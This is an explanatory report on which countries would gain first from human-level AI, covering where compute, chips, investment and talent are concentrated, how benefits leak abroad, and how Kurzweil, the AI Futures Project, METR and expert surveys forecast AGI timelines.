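# Who Would Benefit First from Human-Level AI: Where It Is Being Built and What the Timeline Forecasts Imply

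## What it means for human-level AI to be shared or concentrated

Human-level artificial intelligence, which many researchers call artificial general intelligence or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, such as writing, programming, analysing data and making decisions, at least as well as they do. Forecasters define it somewhat differently, and the choice of definition can move their dates by years. A small group of companies, most of them American or Chinese, are trying to build it. Many more countries want its benefits, and economists, development banks and foreign-policy analysts are now debating which of them will get them.

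That argument has no single answer, partly because it combines the questions of who builds human-level AI, who may use it, and who earns the income from it. A country can do well on one of these and badly on another. Someone who warns that AI is concentrated in a few hands is usually talking about who builds it, while someone who replies that no earlier technology spread so fast is talking about who uses it, so both may be right.

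### Some terms

In this field, a timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone. It is usually a range of dates with probabilities, though some forecasters name a single year, as the futurist Ray Kurzweil did with 2029.

The frontier is the set of most capable AI systems at a given time, together with the organisations that build them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines it by capability, with no fixed threshold for a model's size or the computing power used to build it, so the boundary moves as the technology improves. A country might therefore obtain human-level AI three years after the United States and still be behind the frontier. Its clinics could use that AI to diagnose patients, but the country may be no better off than before relative to the leader in trade or war.

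Compute is the computing power needed to train and run AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) includes in it the chips, the software that manages them and the data centres that house them. Because each use of a model consumes compute, a country without data centres has to rent time in someone else's, even when the model is free.

Some models cost nothing. Training a model produces its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it behaves. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains that this matters so much in debates about openness because other people can then reuse, modify and adapt the model. With a closed model, users send requests to the owner's servers, and the owner can raise the price or refuse the customer.

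### Building, using and earning

Benefit sharing usually means deliberate efforts to widen international access to the gains from AI. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a summary by Clare, Manning and Dennis of work at the research group GovAI, sorts the proposals by whether they would share the resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, or the financial proceeds. These categories closely match building, using and earning, and the summary shows why it is risky to treat them as interchangeable. Money leaves recipients freest to decide what to do with it but may give them no part in developing the technology. Compute and training for local engineers would give them that part, but would also spread abilities that can do harm. Cheap subscriptions might delight a health ministry short of doctors but will do little to reassure a government that fears dependence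 on foreign systems.

Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* (2025) instead divides the field into frontier builders, infrastructure builders and users. It classifies builders more finely, separating the people who make models from those who run data centres, but it has no category for owners.

Suppose a country called Tarvia has no AI laboratory, chip plant or large data centre, but its firms, schools and hospitals use human-level AI all day. This use raises the yearly sales of Tarvian firms by $20 billion while their other costs stay the same. The firms pay $8 billion of that to foreign companies for models and compute. Imported services do not count as domestic production, so Tarvia's gross domestic product rises by $12 billion. Foreign shareholders in these firms receive $3 billion in extra profits, which leaves Tarvians with $9 billion, a little under half of the added sales.

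Tarvia builds no AI but is among the world's heaviest users of it. Its income depends heavily on the fee it pays AI suppliers. If competition among suppliers cut that fee from $8 billion to $2 billion, the extra profits from using AI would come to $18 billion. Foreign shareholders would still take a quarter of them, or $4.5 billion, and Tarvians would keep $13.5 billion without changing how they use AI.

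Economists have started to model this leak. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) considers an economy behind the frontier in which a share of capital and AI income goes abroad. It finds that inequality inside the country may fall because some of the income that would have gone to its richest residents goes to foreigners, but total disposable income falls as well. More equal incomes in Tarvia would therefore be weak evidence that the gains had reached its poor.

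Microsoft concluded from its late-2025 figures that leadership in models and infrastructure does not by itself produce broad adoption, and its estimates for the second quarter of 2026 fit that conclusion. In that quarter, 73.3% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used generative AI, according to a September 2026 report on the Thai news site RYT9. The United States, which builds more of the leading models than any other country, ranked 21st at 33.0%, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The estimates count anyone aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the quarter, whether they asked it one question or rebuilt an accounts department with it, so they are good evidence of how many people use AI but poor evidence of its effect on productivity.

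Countries can also earn money from AI that they neither build nor use. Taiwan makes the vast majority of the world's most advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), in *AI's Economic Winners*, places neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands in the race to lead AI development. Both still earn income from that development, and would probably continue to whichever laboratory reached human-level AI first.

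### Shares, counts and lags

Claims that AI is concentrated rest on one of three kinds of measurement, which do not always agree.

The most common measure of concentration is a share of some total. According to 2025 World Bank figures quoted by CFR, high-income countries have 17% of the world's people but 87% of notable AI models and 91% of venture capital funding. Low-income countries host less than 0.1% of the data-centre capacity that operators rent out to other firms. Shares are easy to compare, but either the United States or China can look dominant depending on which total is used. American models received 93% of visits to large language model sites in August 2025, according to a RAND analysis that CFR reports, while China took nearly 70% of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024 and 2025. The site visits also exclude people who download a model and run it themselves, and being able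 to do so is a main attraction of the Chinese open-weight models.

A separate concern is whether a buyer who falls out with one supplier can go to another, which depends on the number of independent actors. Microsoft's researchers counted seven countries with frontier-level models in late 2025, according to Help Net Security's *The next tech divide is written in AI diffusion*: the United States, China, France, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Canada and Israel. It is unclear how many of the seven are independent. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, uses a distinction between a "Compute North", whose governments have priority access to AI chips and legal authority over them, and a "Compute South" that has to rent. A laboratory that trains its models on rented foreign chips counts as a separate actor only while the foreign government allows the rental.

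Another measure is lag, in months or years. A capability lag is the time between the frontier reaching some level of ability and another developer reaching it. The same Microsoft researchers put China less than six months behind the United States. An adoption lag is the time between a technology's productive use in leading economies and comparable use elsewhere. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) estimates that steam engines took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20, and notes that middle-income countries supplied half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. ChatGPT did spread faster, but the comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because middle-income countries are easier to reach than the poorest ones, and visiting a website is easier than putting a technology to productive use.

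A developer whose lag behind the leader stays constant in time can still fall further behind in ability if AI progress speeds up. If a measure of AI ability doubles every twelve months, a developer six months behind has about 70% of the leader's score. If the doubling time shrinks to three months, the same developer has only a quarter of the leader's score.

### From a forecast to a beneficiary

CFR argues that the deployment of AI is fairly independent of its development, and that the United States and China will not necessarily gain the most from it. It observes that much of the analysis of AI's economic winners starts by assuming that countries leading development have a large built-in advantage, and it accepts that the advantage exists. A similar assumption underlies the inference that, because human-level AI is near and a few countries do most of the work on it, the countries where that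 work is most intensive will benefit first. A country could, however, gain first without gaining the most, or the reverse.

Spelled out, the inference needs five links.

1. Human-level AI has to arrive while the present leaders still lead. A late date would break this link, because the ingredients of leadership move around. About 37% of the top AI researchers now work for Chinese organisations and 32% for American ones, by the figures CFR gives, and if the trend of the past ten years continued, researchers based in China could outnumber those based in the United States by two to one in 2028. A map of today's laboratories would be a poor guide to 2045.

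2. One of the present leaders has to get there first. Each of them depends on others for something it cannot quickly replace: the United States relies on Taiwan for advanced chips and on China for rare earths, and China is short of the best chips. A long interruption in supply could hold back either. So could a discovery that let a laboratory reach human level with far less compute, since developers who cannot afford the present price of entry would then be in the running.

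3. The lead has to last long enough to be worth something. If rivals match the first system within months, or somebody releases an open-weight model of the same ability, the first country has little time in which to turn its head start into products and profits. *Beyond the Binary* describes open-weight models as catching up with closed ones in only a few months.

4. People in the first builder's country have to put the technology to work sooner, or better, than people elsewhere. America's 21st place is a warning here. The Center for Global Development's *A New Industrial Revolution* argues that workers in developing countries can get much of the benefit with reliable broadband and no national laboratory or chip maker at all. Broadband is a large condition, however. In low-income countries, by the same think tank's figures, only a fifth of people had used the internet in the previous three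 months and fewer than half had electricity. Where those conditions persist, richer countries will benefit first whoever builds the model.

5. The income has to go to people who live in the first builder's country. Economists use the word rents for what owners earn beyond the level that competition would leave them, and AI rents are what the owners of models, chips and data centres earn in this way. Competition could wear them away, and the commentator Graylin (2026), in *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, argues that the first laboratory to reach AGI will not capture the tens of trillions of dollars it is chasing. Foreign shareholders and suppliers could also receive a large part of whatever profits remain.

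Each of the five links may look fairly solid on its own, but the chain holds only if all of them do. If, for illustration, each link had an 80% chance of holding given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain would hold about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If a link fails, the forecast alone no longer shows who would benefit first, but that doesn't establish the opposite conclusion. The United States, for example, could earn disappointing profits from human-level AI and still gain early by using it well.

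Most of the disagreement is about what happens after someone builds human-level AI. Some expect the technology to soon become cheap enough to spread almost everywhere, and Kurzweil's argument from falling prices is a well-known example of this view. Others expect early leads to compound, possibly until rivals can no longer close the gap through policy or competition. Sytsma (2026) defines such a lead in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the research organisation RAND.

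Sytsma says the two sides have mostly traded intuitions and lack a shared way to tell a temporary lead from a lasting one. They differ little about the early years. *AI and the Economy* (2026) predicts that falling costs and competition will eventually spread the gains, but that large technology firms, owners of AI-related capital and early adopters will take more of them at the start. Both expectations could also hold if one is about access to AI and the other is about ownership of it. Tarvians might be using the same AI as everyone else within a year of its release, at a falling price, while the foreign owners of the data centres spend each year's profits on building more of them.

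## Who is trying to build it, and why the leaders are few

Whether today's leaders reach human-level AI first depends partly on how many serious rivals they have. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), an American think tank, has twice tried to list every project aiming to build AGI. In 2017, *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* found 45 projects in 30 countries. The *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum) found 72 projects in 37 countries.

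### Counting projects

Most of that growth came from better searching. Both surveys drew on earlier lists, keyword searches of the web, and the journal and conferences of the small research field whose members call it AGI. The 2020 team also used readers' suggestions, the company database Crunchbase, and GitHub, a website where programmers share code. When the team counted the projects active in 2017 again, it found 70, in 36 countries, so the true increase over three years was about two projects.

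The United States led 32 of the 72 projects in 2020, China five and the United Kingdom four. Australia, Canada, Russia and Switzerland led three each, India led two, and 15 other countries led one each. Two projects gave no location. Besides these 23 lead countries, another 14 were listed only because they had a partner institution or a branch office. The Human Brain Project, a European consortium, was present in 19 countries. Ethiopia was the only African country listed, as a partner in an open-source project called OpenCog.

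The projects also differed in size, with the largest having over 100 times the staff of the smallest. Thirty were small, generally with five or fewer full-time staff, and some of those were one person's hobby. Only four were large, with roughly 50 people or more: OpenAI, Google's DeepMind, and two brain-research projects in Lausanne. Counting each project equally therefore makes the effort look far more widely shared than it was.

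The survey was also a poor guide to who would lead five years later. Today's leading models are built with deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data. Fitzgerald and colleagues left out groups that worked only on deep learning unless they said they were trying to build AGI, because there were too many to examine individually. The team looked for an AGI project at the Chinese company Alibaba and found none, yet in 2025 only OpenAI and Google released more notable models. GCRI came closer in 2017, when it observed that all six projects in China were small but that some belonged to organisations with the resources to expand them quickly.

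### The field in 2026

More recent figures measure how much each country puts into AI or produces, and by most of them very few countries lead. The figures below come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation of AI statistics; from *Geopolitics of AI* and *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks models and chips; and from The Next Web (2026). The figures on researchers come from CFR.

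| Measure | United States | China | Everyone else | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models released in 2025 | 50 | 30 | South Korea 5; Canada, France, Hong Kong and the UK 1 each | Stanford HAI |
| AI compute acquired since 2022, by where the chips went | 72% | about 10% | about 18% | Epoch AI |
| AI compute at the end of 2025, by owner | over 70% (five firms alone) | just over 5% | under 25%, including other US firms | Epoch AI |
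| Private AI investment in 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | not given | The Next Web |
| Top AI researchers, by employer | 32% | 37% | about 31% | CFR |

Epoch AI's staff pick the notable models by hand. A model qualifies if it advanced the state of the art, was historically important or was widely cited, so the list includes models that were never near the frontier. A model counts for a country if at least one of its authors works at an institution there. Poleg charts the same database by training compute and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of it. South Korea's five models account for very little.

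The investment figures cover only private money. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* cautions that China's state guidance funds, which invest on the government's behalf, complicate the comparison. Those funds would have to be very large to close a gap of 23 to one.

China leads the table only on talent, a measure that depends heavily on who is counted. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) reproduces a ranking by *The Economist*, based on where researchers with papers at a leading conference work, that also puts China and the United States well ahead. Stanford HAI counts a much broader group, people who write AI papers, file patents or build models, and finds 220,520 in the United States, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. Its data exclude China, so they can't show whether China or the United States has more. They do show that a country such as India can have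 many AI specialists but few frontier models.

### Where the chips are, who owns them and who rents them

Epoch AI traces chips to their destinations mainly through customs records. This works because companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan (何, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, 2026). By this measure, the American share is still growing and reached 78% of the computing power acquired in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the computing power because it relies more on weaker chips, partly due to American export controls.

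Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This is nearly the same as the share of chips located in the United States, but that is partly a coincidence, because American firms keep some of their chips abroad and many other companies own chips in the United States.

The 5% figure for Chinese companies leaves out smuggled chips and any compute they rent overseas. Epoch AI's median estimate is that the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, though the number could be as low as 290,000 or as high as 1.6 million. Adding the median would raise China's share to about 8%. Other Chinese capacity may also be missing, since Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the available data on Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound.

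The companies that train the models often do not own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. A company can therefore reach the frontier with rented compute, at least when the supplier is in the same country.

A country that has to rent chips from abroad is in a more delicate position. The Oxford researchers Vili Lehdonvirta, Boxi Wu and Zoe Jay Hawkins have sorted countries into three groups, which TIME describes. The "Compute North" has the most advanced chips. The "Compute South" has some older ones, good enough to run AI systems but not to train them. In "Compute Deserts" nobody offers any chips for hire. *Position* merges the South and the deserts into one group that has to rent. The difference matters to a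 hospital that has to keep patients' records inside the country, because in the Compute South it could still run a model locally.

The same researchers later found specialised AI data centres in only 32 countries, The Decoder reports. American companies ran 87 AI hubs around the world, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. Far more countries therefore host AI data centres than have companies that run them. The researchers worked from the websites of nine large cloud providers, so their count misses clusters that a laboratory or government builds for its own use.

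An Oxford and Aalto University study, reposted in Chinese as *人工智能计算主权*, separates three kinds of control over AI computing: having data centres on your territory, having domestic companies own them, and having domestic companies supply the chips. Suppose an American cloud company opened Tarvia's first AI data centre and filled it with Nvidia chips. Tarvia would gain only the first kind of control, which would give its courts and tax inspectors some authority over the building. The owner and the chip supplier would both still be American.

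Lehdonvirta told the NZ Herald that compute producers could gain the sort of influence that oil producers have had. The comparison is useful but limited, because a country without data centres can in principle build some, which it can't do with oil deposits.

### Why so few can compete

The most obvious obstacle is the cost of training. Leading developers have stopped publishing many details of their training runs, but a run's power use gives a rough idea of its cost. According to Stanford HAI, training the most compute-intensive models in its data, such as xAI's Grok 3, required more than 100 megawatts. An H100 chip draws about 0.7 kilowatts, or 1.75 including cooling, networking and other equipment, so 100 megawatts can power about 57,000 chips. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) puts the price of AI chips in the tens of thousands of dollars each. At an assumed $30,000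 each, the chips alone would cost about $1.7 billion.

The developer still has the chips when training ends. If the chips last four years and the run takes 100 days, the run uses up only about $120 million of their value. Many governments could afford that, and a developer that rents chips might pay closer to that amount than to the full purchase price. But the renter would need to find someone with 57,000 chips to spare for 100 days, and would also have to pay for staff, experiments and failed runs.

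The world's AI compute has also grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a developer has to multiply its compute by about 36 in three years just to keep its share. Growth has slowed somewhat, with the computing power of the chips sold each quarter rising about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

Cheaper methods could lower the barrier. Stanford HAI says that Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, a model from the American non-profit Ai2, gets results comparable to Grok 4's on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, thanks to more careful selection of training data. "Comparable" may be generous, since the same report gives scores of 78.1% for Olmo 3 and 92.7% for Grok 4 on a 2025 mathematics competition. The larger problem is that the leaders can use better methods too. If the cost of building a given model halves, a newcomer can build it sooner, but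 a leader can also spend the savings on building a better one.

Money does not help if there are no chips to buy. Companies such as Nvidia, whose chips provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, design the chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, using lithography machines that only ASML makes. TSMC then packages them with stacks of very fast memory, which come mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* tracks three critical inputs (advanced wafers, packaging and memory), and its data on wafers and packaging cover only TSMC.

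CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, says chip production now limits how fast AI compute can grow, because new factories take years to build. This shortage probably favours the current leaders, since they can place huge orders well in advance.

Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, which weakens Nvidia's hold on the market but not TSMC's, because TSMC manufactures virtually every leading AI chip. TSMC's new factories in the United States, which began operating in 2025, reduce the supply's dependence on Taiwan but not on TSMC. Huawei is making the main attempt to build a separate supply. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and thinks the figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory.

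American chipmakers also depend on China. More than 5% of the equipment and materials they buy originates there, and China has about 90% of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors, according to Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*. Still, Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

Chips also need electricity, and data centres need planning permission. The power capacity of the world's AI data centres more than doubled during 2025, from 13.5 to 29.6 gigawatts, about New York state's peak demand. Planning rules can hold back a country that has both money and engineers. The Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access 2024* (2024) reports that these rules were slowing the expansion of both energy and data centres in the United Kingdom.

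Electricity supply is the obstacle an ordinary government can most easily change, because it can approve power stations and grid connections without help from Taiwan. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that democracies have only a narrow window to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. The best chips do about ten times as much computation per watt as those of a decade ago, but models have grown faster than that, so efficiency gains only partly offset the need for more power.

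Someone has to pay for all this before it earns anything. Epoch AI estimates that worldwide capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, and public budgets are far smaller. By Stanford HAI's count, the British government committed a total of $1.6 billion to AI contracts from 2013 to 2024, slightly less than the chips in the example above would cost. The US government spent about $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants over the same period, a fourteenth of what American private investors put in during 2025.

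The leaders attract investment partly because they already have customers. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI, so the Chinese firms have much less income to justify building new data centres.

Capital could become less decisive if the leading laboratories could no longer grow by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute. Most of that compute probably does not go to frontier laboratories now, so the leaders can expand faster than the total supply. Epoch AI thinks they may hold a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend on how fast the world makes chips. Some investors might also stop funding the laboratories before any of them reaches AGI, if Graylin is right that the first to do so will not capture the profits it is chasing.

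Finally, the people who know how to train these models tend to work near one another. California received $218 billion of private AI investment in 2025, about three-quarters of the American total and more than 17 times China's. The clustering matters more now that laboratories publish less, because engineers have few ways to learn how a frontier laboratory trains its models other than working at one. In 2020, 33 of the 72 projects in the GCRI survey had code that anyone could download. Of the 95 notable models released in 2025, 80 came without their training code and only four had fully open-source training code.

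Migration could spread that knowledge. According to Stanford HAI, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year, though more still arrive than leave. Even if many more left than arrived, they might not create new frontier laboratories, because they would be moving to places that lack the chips and the capital. Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI authors and inventors per head of any country in the data, but neither appears on Stanford HAI's list of countries that produced notable models in 2025.

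### National efforts outside the two leaders

Many governments have decided that they cannot leave AI to the United States and China. Shimabukuro (2026), in a ranking of countries written with help from ChatGPT, names six countries with growing national compute projects, including Germany, India and the United Kingdom, and finds open-weight laboratories in countries such as France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Such lists, like the GCRI surveys, group very different activities together. Training a new model near the frontier is much harder than adapting someone else's open-weight model to a local language, and hosting a foreign company's data centre requires no model.

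South Korea has the best claim to be third. It produced five notable models in 2025, four of them from LG's research arm. Two of the three leading makers of AI memory are Korean, so the country also controls something the leaders need. In 2025 its government chose five teams, including LG's, to build national models. The teams are trying to train models from scratch, though with a small fraction of the compute the American laboratories use.

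Europe is harder to classify. France's Mistral trains its own models, and Microsoft's researchers counted France among the seven countries with frontier-level models, but *Position* puts Mistral in the second tier, along with G42 of the United Arab Emirates. The United Kingdom is home to Google's DeepMind, one of the strongest laboratories in the world. British engineers may well help build the first human-level AI, and Britain would tax their salaries, but an American company would make the decisions about the model and keep most of the profit.

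In 2025, the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI data centres. Even so, Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe will have only about 5% of the world's AI compute in 2031. The United States would have nearly 70%, roughly its current share, while China would have 15% and all other countries 11%.

India and Japan have mostly tried to make compute cheaper for local developers. The IndiaAI Mission, approved in 2024, subsidises access to chips, and Japan's GENIAC programme is similar. Some of the resulting work adapts existing models. In 2025 the Indian company Sarvam released a model for Indian languages built on one of Mistral's. Adaptation is a sensible way to get useful AI to people whom the big laboratories serve badly, and it costs very little compared with frontier training. However, developers who adapt models can only start from those that others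 have chosen to release.

The Gulf states have money and energy. They invest in AI, and Abu Dhabi's G42 develops models, but the region's largest role is probably hosting data centres. In 2025 G42, OpenAI and several other companies announced a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, with about ten times the power of the training run in the earlier example. A host earns rent and may get chips sooner, but it also takes on some of the risk. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that such sites may attract adversaries who want to harm a rival. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data-centre expansion and disrupt the Gulf's investment in AI.

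## When forecasters expect human-level AI

Ray Kurzweil's forecast is probably the best known. People often shorten it to "human-level AI in the 2030s", which merges three claims about different dates.

Kurzweil expects human-level AI by 2029. He first gave that date in 1999 and repeated it in a 2024 Science Friday radio interview, *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil*. He also expects AI to pass the Turing test by then, meaning that a judge exchanging text messages with a person and a machine could not tell which was which.

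Kurzweil claims that in the 2030s people will merge with machines much more closely than they do through their phones. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he outlined a "2030 scenario" for the human brain and described microscopic robots in its blood vessels that would add to its intelligence.

He predicts the Singularity for 2045 and has described it in several ways. In the radio interview, it is the point when people can extend their thinking into the cloud. In BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, it is the point when people no longer control AI. Only the 2029 date matters for estimating when AI could do a Tarvian accountant's job.

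### Extending the curve

Kurzweil starts from the price-performance of computing, the calculations per second that an inflation-adjusted dollar buys. He plots it on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth makes a straight line. He then estimates how much computation a human brain does and extends the line until that amount becomes affordable. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Society*, a 2017 Council on Foreign Relations talk, he said that he first projected the curve in 1981, from data going back to the 1890 census, and that computing had followed it ever since.

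Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power has fallen a great deal. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, which reconstructs the argument of his 2005 book, he estimated that all living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second. Divided among the 6.5 billion people then alive, that is about 10¹⁶ each. In the 2024 interview, he said that a trillion (10¹²) would match a human.

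The later figure is about 10,000 times smaller, a difference of 13 doublings. In the book, price-performance was doubling about once a year, so the new estimate should have made his date about 13 years earlier, but he kept it at 2029.

The hardware curve therefore can't determine the date. By Kurzweil's 2024 figures, a dollar bought 135 billion calculations per second. At that price, a trillion calculations per second would cost about $7, and even the 2005 estimate for one brain would cost only $74,000, which any large laboratory could afford. In the book's timetable, supercomputers would reach the brain's capacity by about 2010 and personal computers by about 2020. He expected software to take longer, with good models of human intelligence arriving by the mid-2020s.

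The 2045 date requires computing power per dollar to grow much faster. In AI Impacts' reconstruction, $1,000 buys about 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s. If the world spends $1 trillion a year on computing, each year's new hardware then matches all human brains combined (10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶). By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10²⁶ calculations per second, so a year's new hardware has a billion times the computing power of all human brains. That billionfold rise takes about 30 doublings, or one every five or six months.

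In 2005 Kurzweil argued that the growth rate was itself rising, but in 2024 he called the curve an absolutely straight line. At a steady one doubling a year, reaching a billion times human capacity would take until the 2060s. AI Impacts also finds it unclear why the Singularity should require that multiple and not a smaller one.

The main objection to the method is that hardware isn't enough, because someone also has to write software that makes good use of it. Kurzweil agrees, calling hardware "necessary but not sufficient" in the book. He argued in 2005 that researchers would learn to write the software by studying the brain, since the resolution of brain scans was doubling every year. AI Impacts replies that he never worked out how many years this would take, so he had not shown that the software would be ready when the hardware was.

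Developers instead used deep learning, which owes little to brain scans. Kurzweil's broader answer in 2017, that software also improves exponentially, has held up better. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, a review for RAND Europe (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), reports that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months. Kurzweil could still be right about 2029, even though he was wrong in 2005 about how human-level AI would be built.

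Other people's dates have also moved towards his. By his account, the average estimate at a Stanford conference after his 1999 forecast was about 100 years, the consensus at a 2006 conference was 50 years, and by 2017 it was 20 to 30. His recollections are not consistent, since in 2017 he remembered the Stanford figure as hundreds of years. But in surveys since, researchers' dates have also moved earlier.

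### Forecasts in late 2026

The current evidence comes from three kinds of work. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, a small group that builds models of AI progress. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports tests by the evaluation organisation METR. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) is a survey of experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events).

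| Source | Milestone | Method | Whose view or performance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI that can replace all human AI researchers | Extrapolation and a model of AI speeding up AI research | The project's own authors | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | The same | The same | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
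| Kinniment and colleagues, November | No final milestone | Tests, largely on software tasks | AI models, compared with skilled people | Task length doubles about every 3.6 months |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Survey | AI experts; superforecasters | Medians of 2050 and 2047 |

The AI Futures Project's nearer milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which AI reaches when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. As recently as August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the author who forecasts the earliest dates, gave only even odds of this happening before 2029.

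METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) changed the group's mind. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In August, even Kokotajlo had forecast less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

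The group then projected the trend forward in several ways. One method extrapolates AI's "research taste", or skill in choosing what to investigate and how, and gives July or September 2027. Another extrapolates how much faster staff say AI makes them, and gives mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because several of the methods rely on what METR or Anthropic reported about a single company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of what it saw had more than one plausible interpretation. The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, although Lifland and colleagues urge companies and governments to slow it.

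METR measures an AI model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 50% of the time. To find it, METR records how long skilled people take to do a large set of tasks, then gives the same tasks to the model. The highest time horizon that Kinniment and colleagues report for a public model is 27 hours, though a model with that horizon might finish such a task in minutes.

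If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year, it would go from 27 hours to 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, by about September 2028. The trend doesn't show whether AI would be at human level by then. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough even to automate coding at an AI company.

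The growth rate seems more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. At the current pace, an error of that size would shift a forecast date by only about four months.

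Naam (2026) makes a more serious criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that success on test tasks overstates what AI can do in real work. He compares extrapolations of METR's measure with internal figures from two AI companies, all at an 80% success rate. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. At METR's growth rate, a 33-fold gap is about 18 months of progress, which would delay the forecasts without overturning them. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon is growing far more slowly than the extrapolations imply. If he is right, the delay would keep getting longer.

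METR's own tests suggest one possible reason. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models do better when a computer can check the answer than when the task requires judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. This is some evidence against the AI Futures Project's dates, because deciding what is worth testing is a large part of research taste.

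The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. These figures assume that most of the panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Multiplying the two medians gives only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), and the overall chance does not reach 50% until the late 2050s. Combining medians in this way gives only a rough estimate.

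The panel has also underestimated recent progress. In April and May 2026, its median expert expected the longest time horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR measured 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. The same experts did not expect eight hours until 2030. Todd had predicted about six hours by the end of 2026, and in October thought that was on track (*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026).

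Todd, who is also on the panel, compared many such forecasts with what happened. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists predicted. AI reached 94% by September. Superforecasters underestimated the pace of progress more often than AI experts did, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

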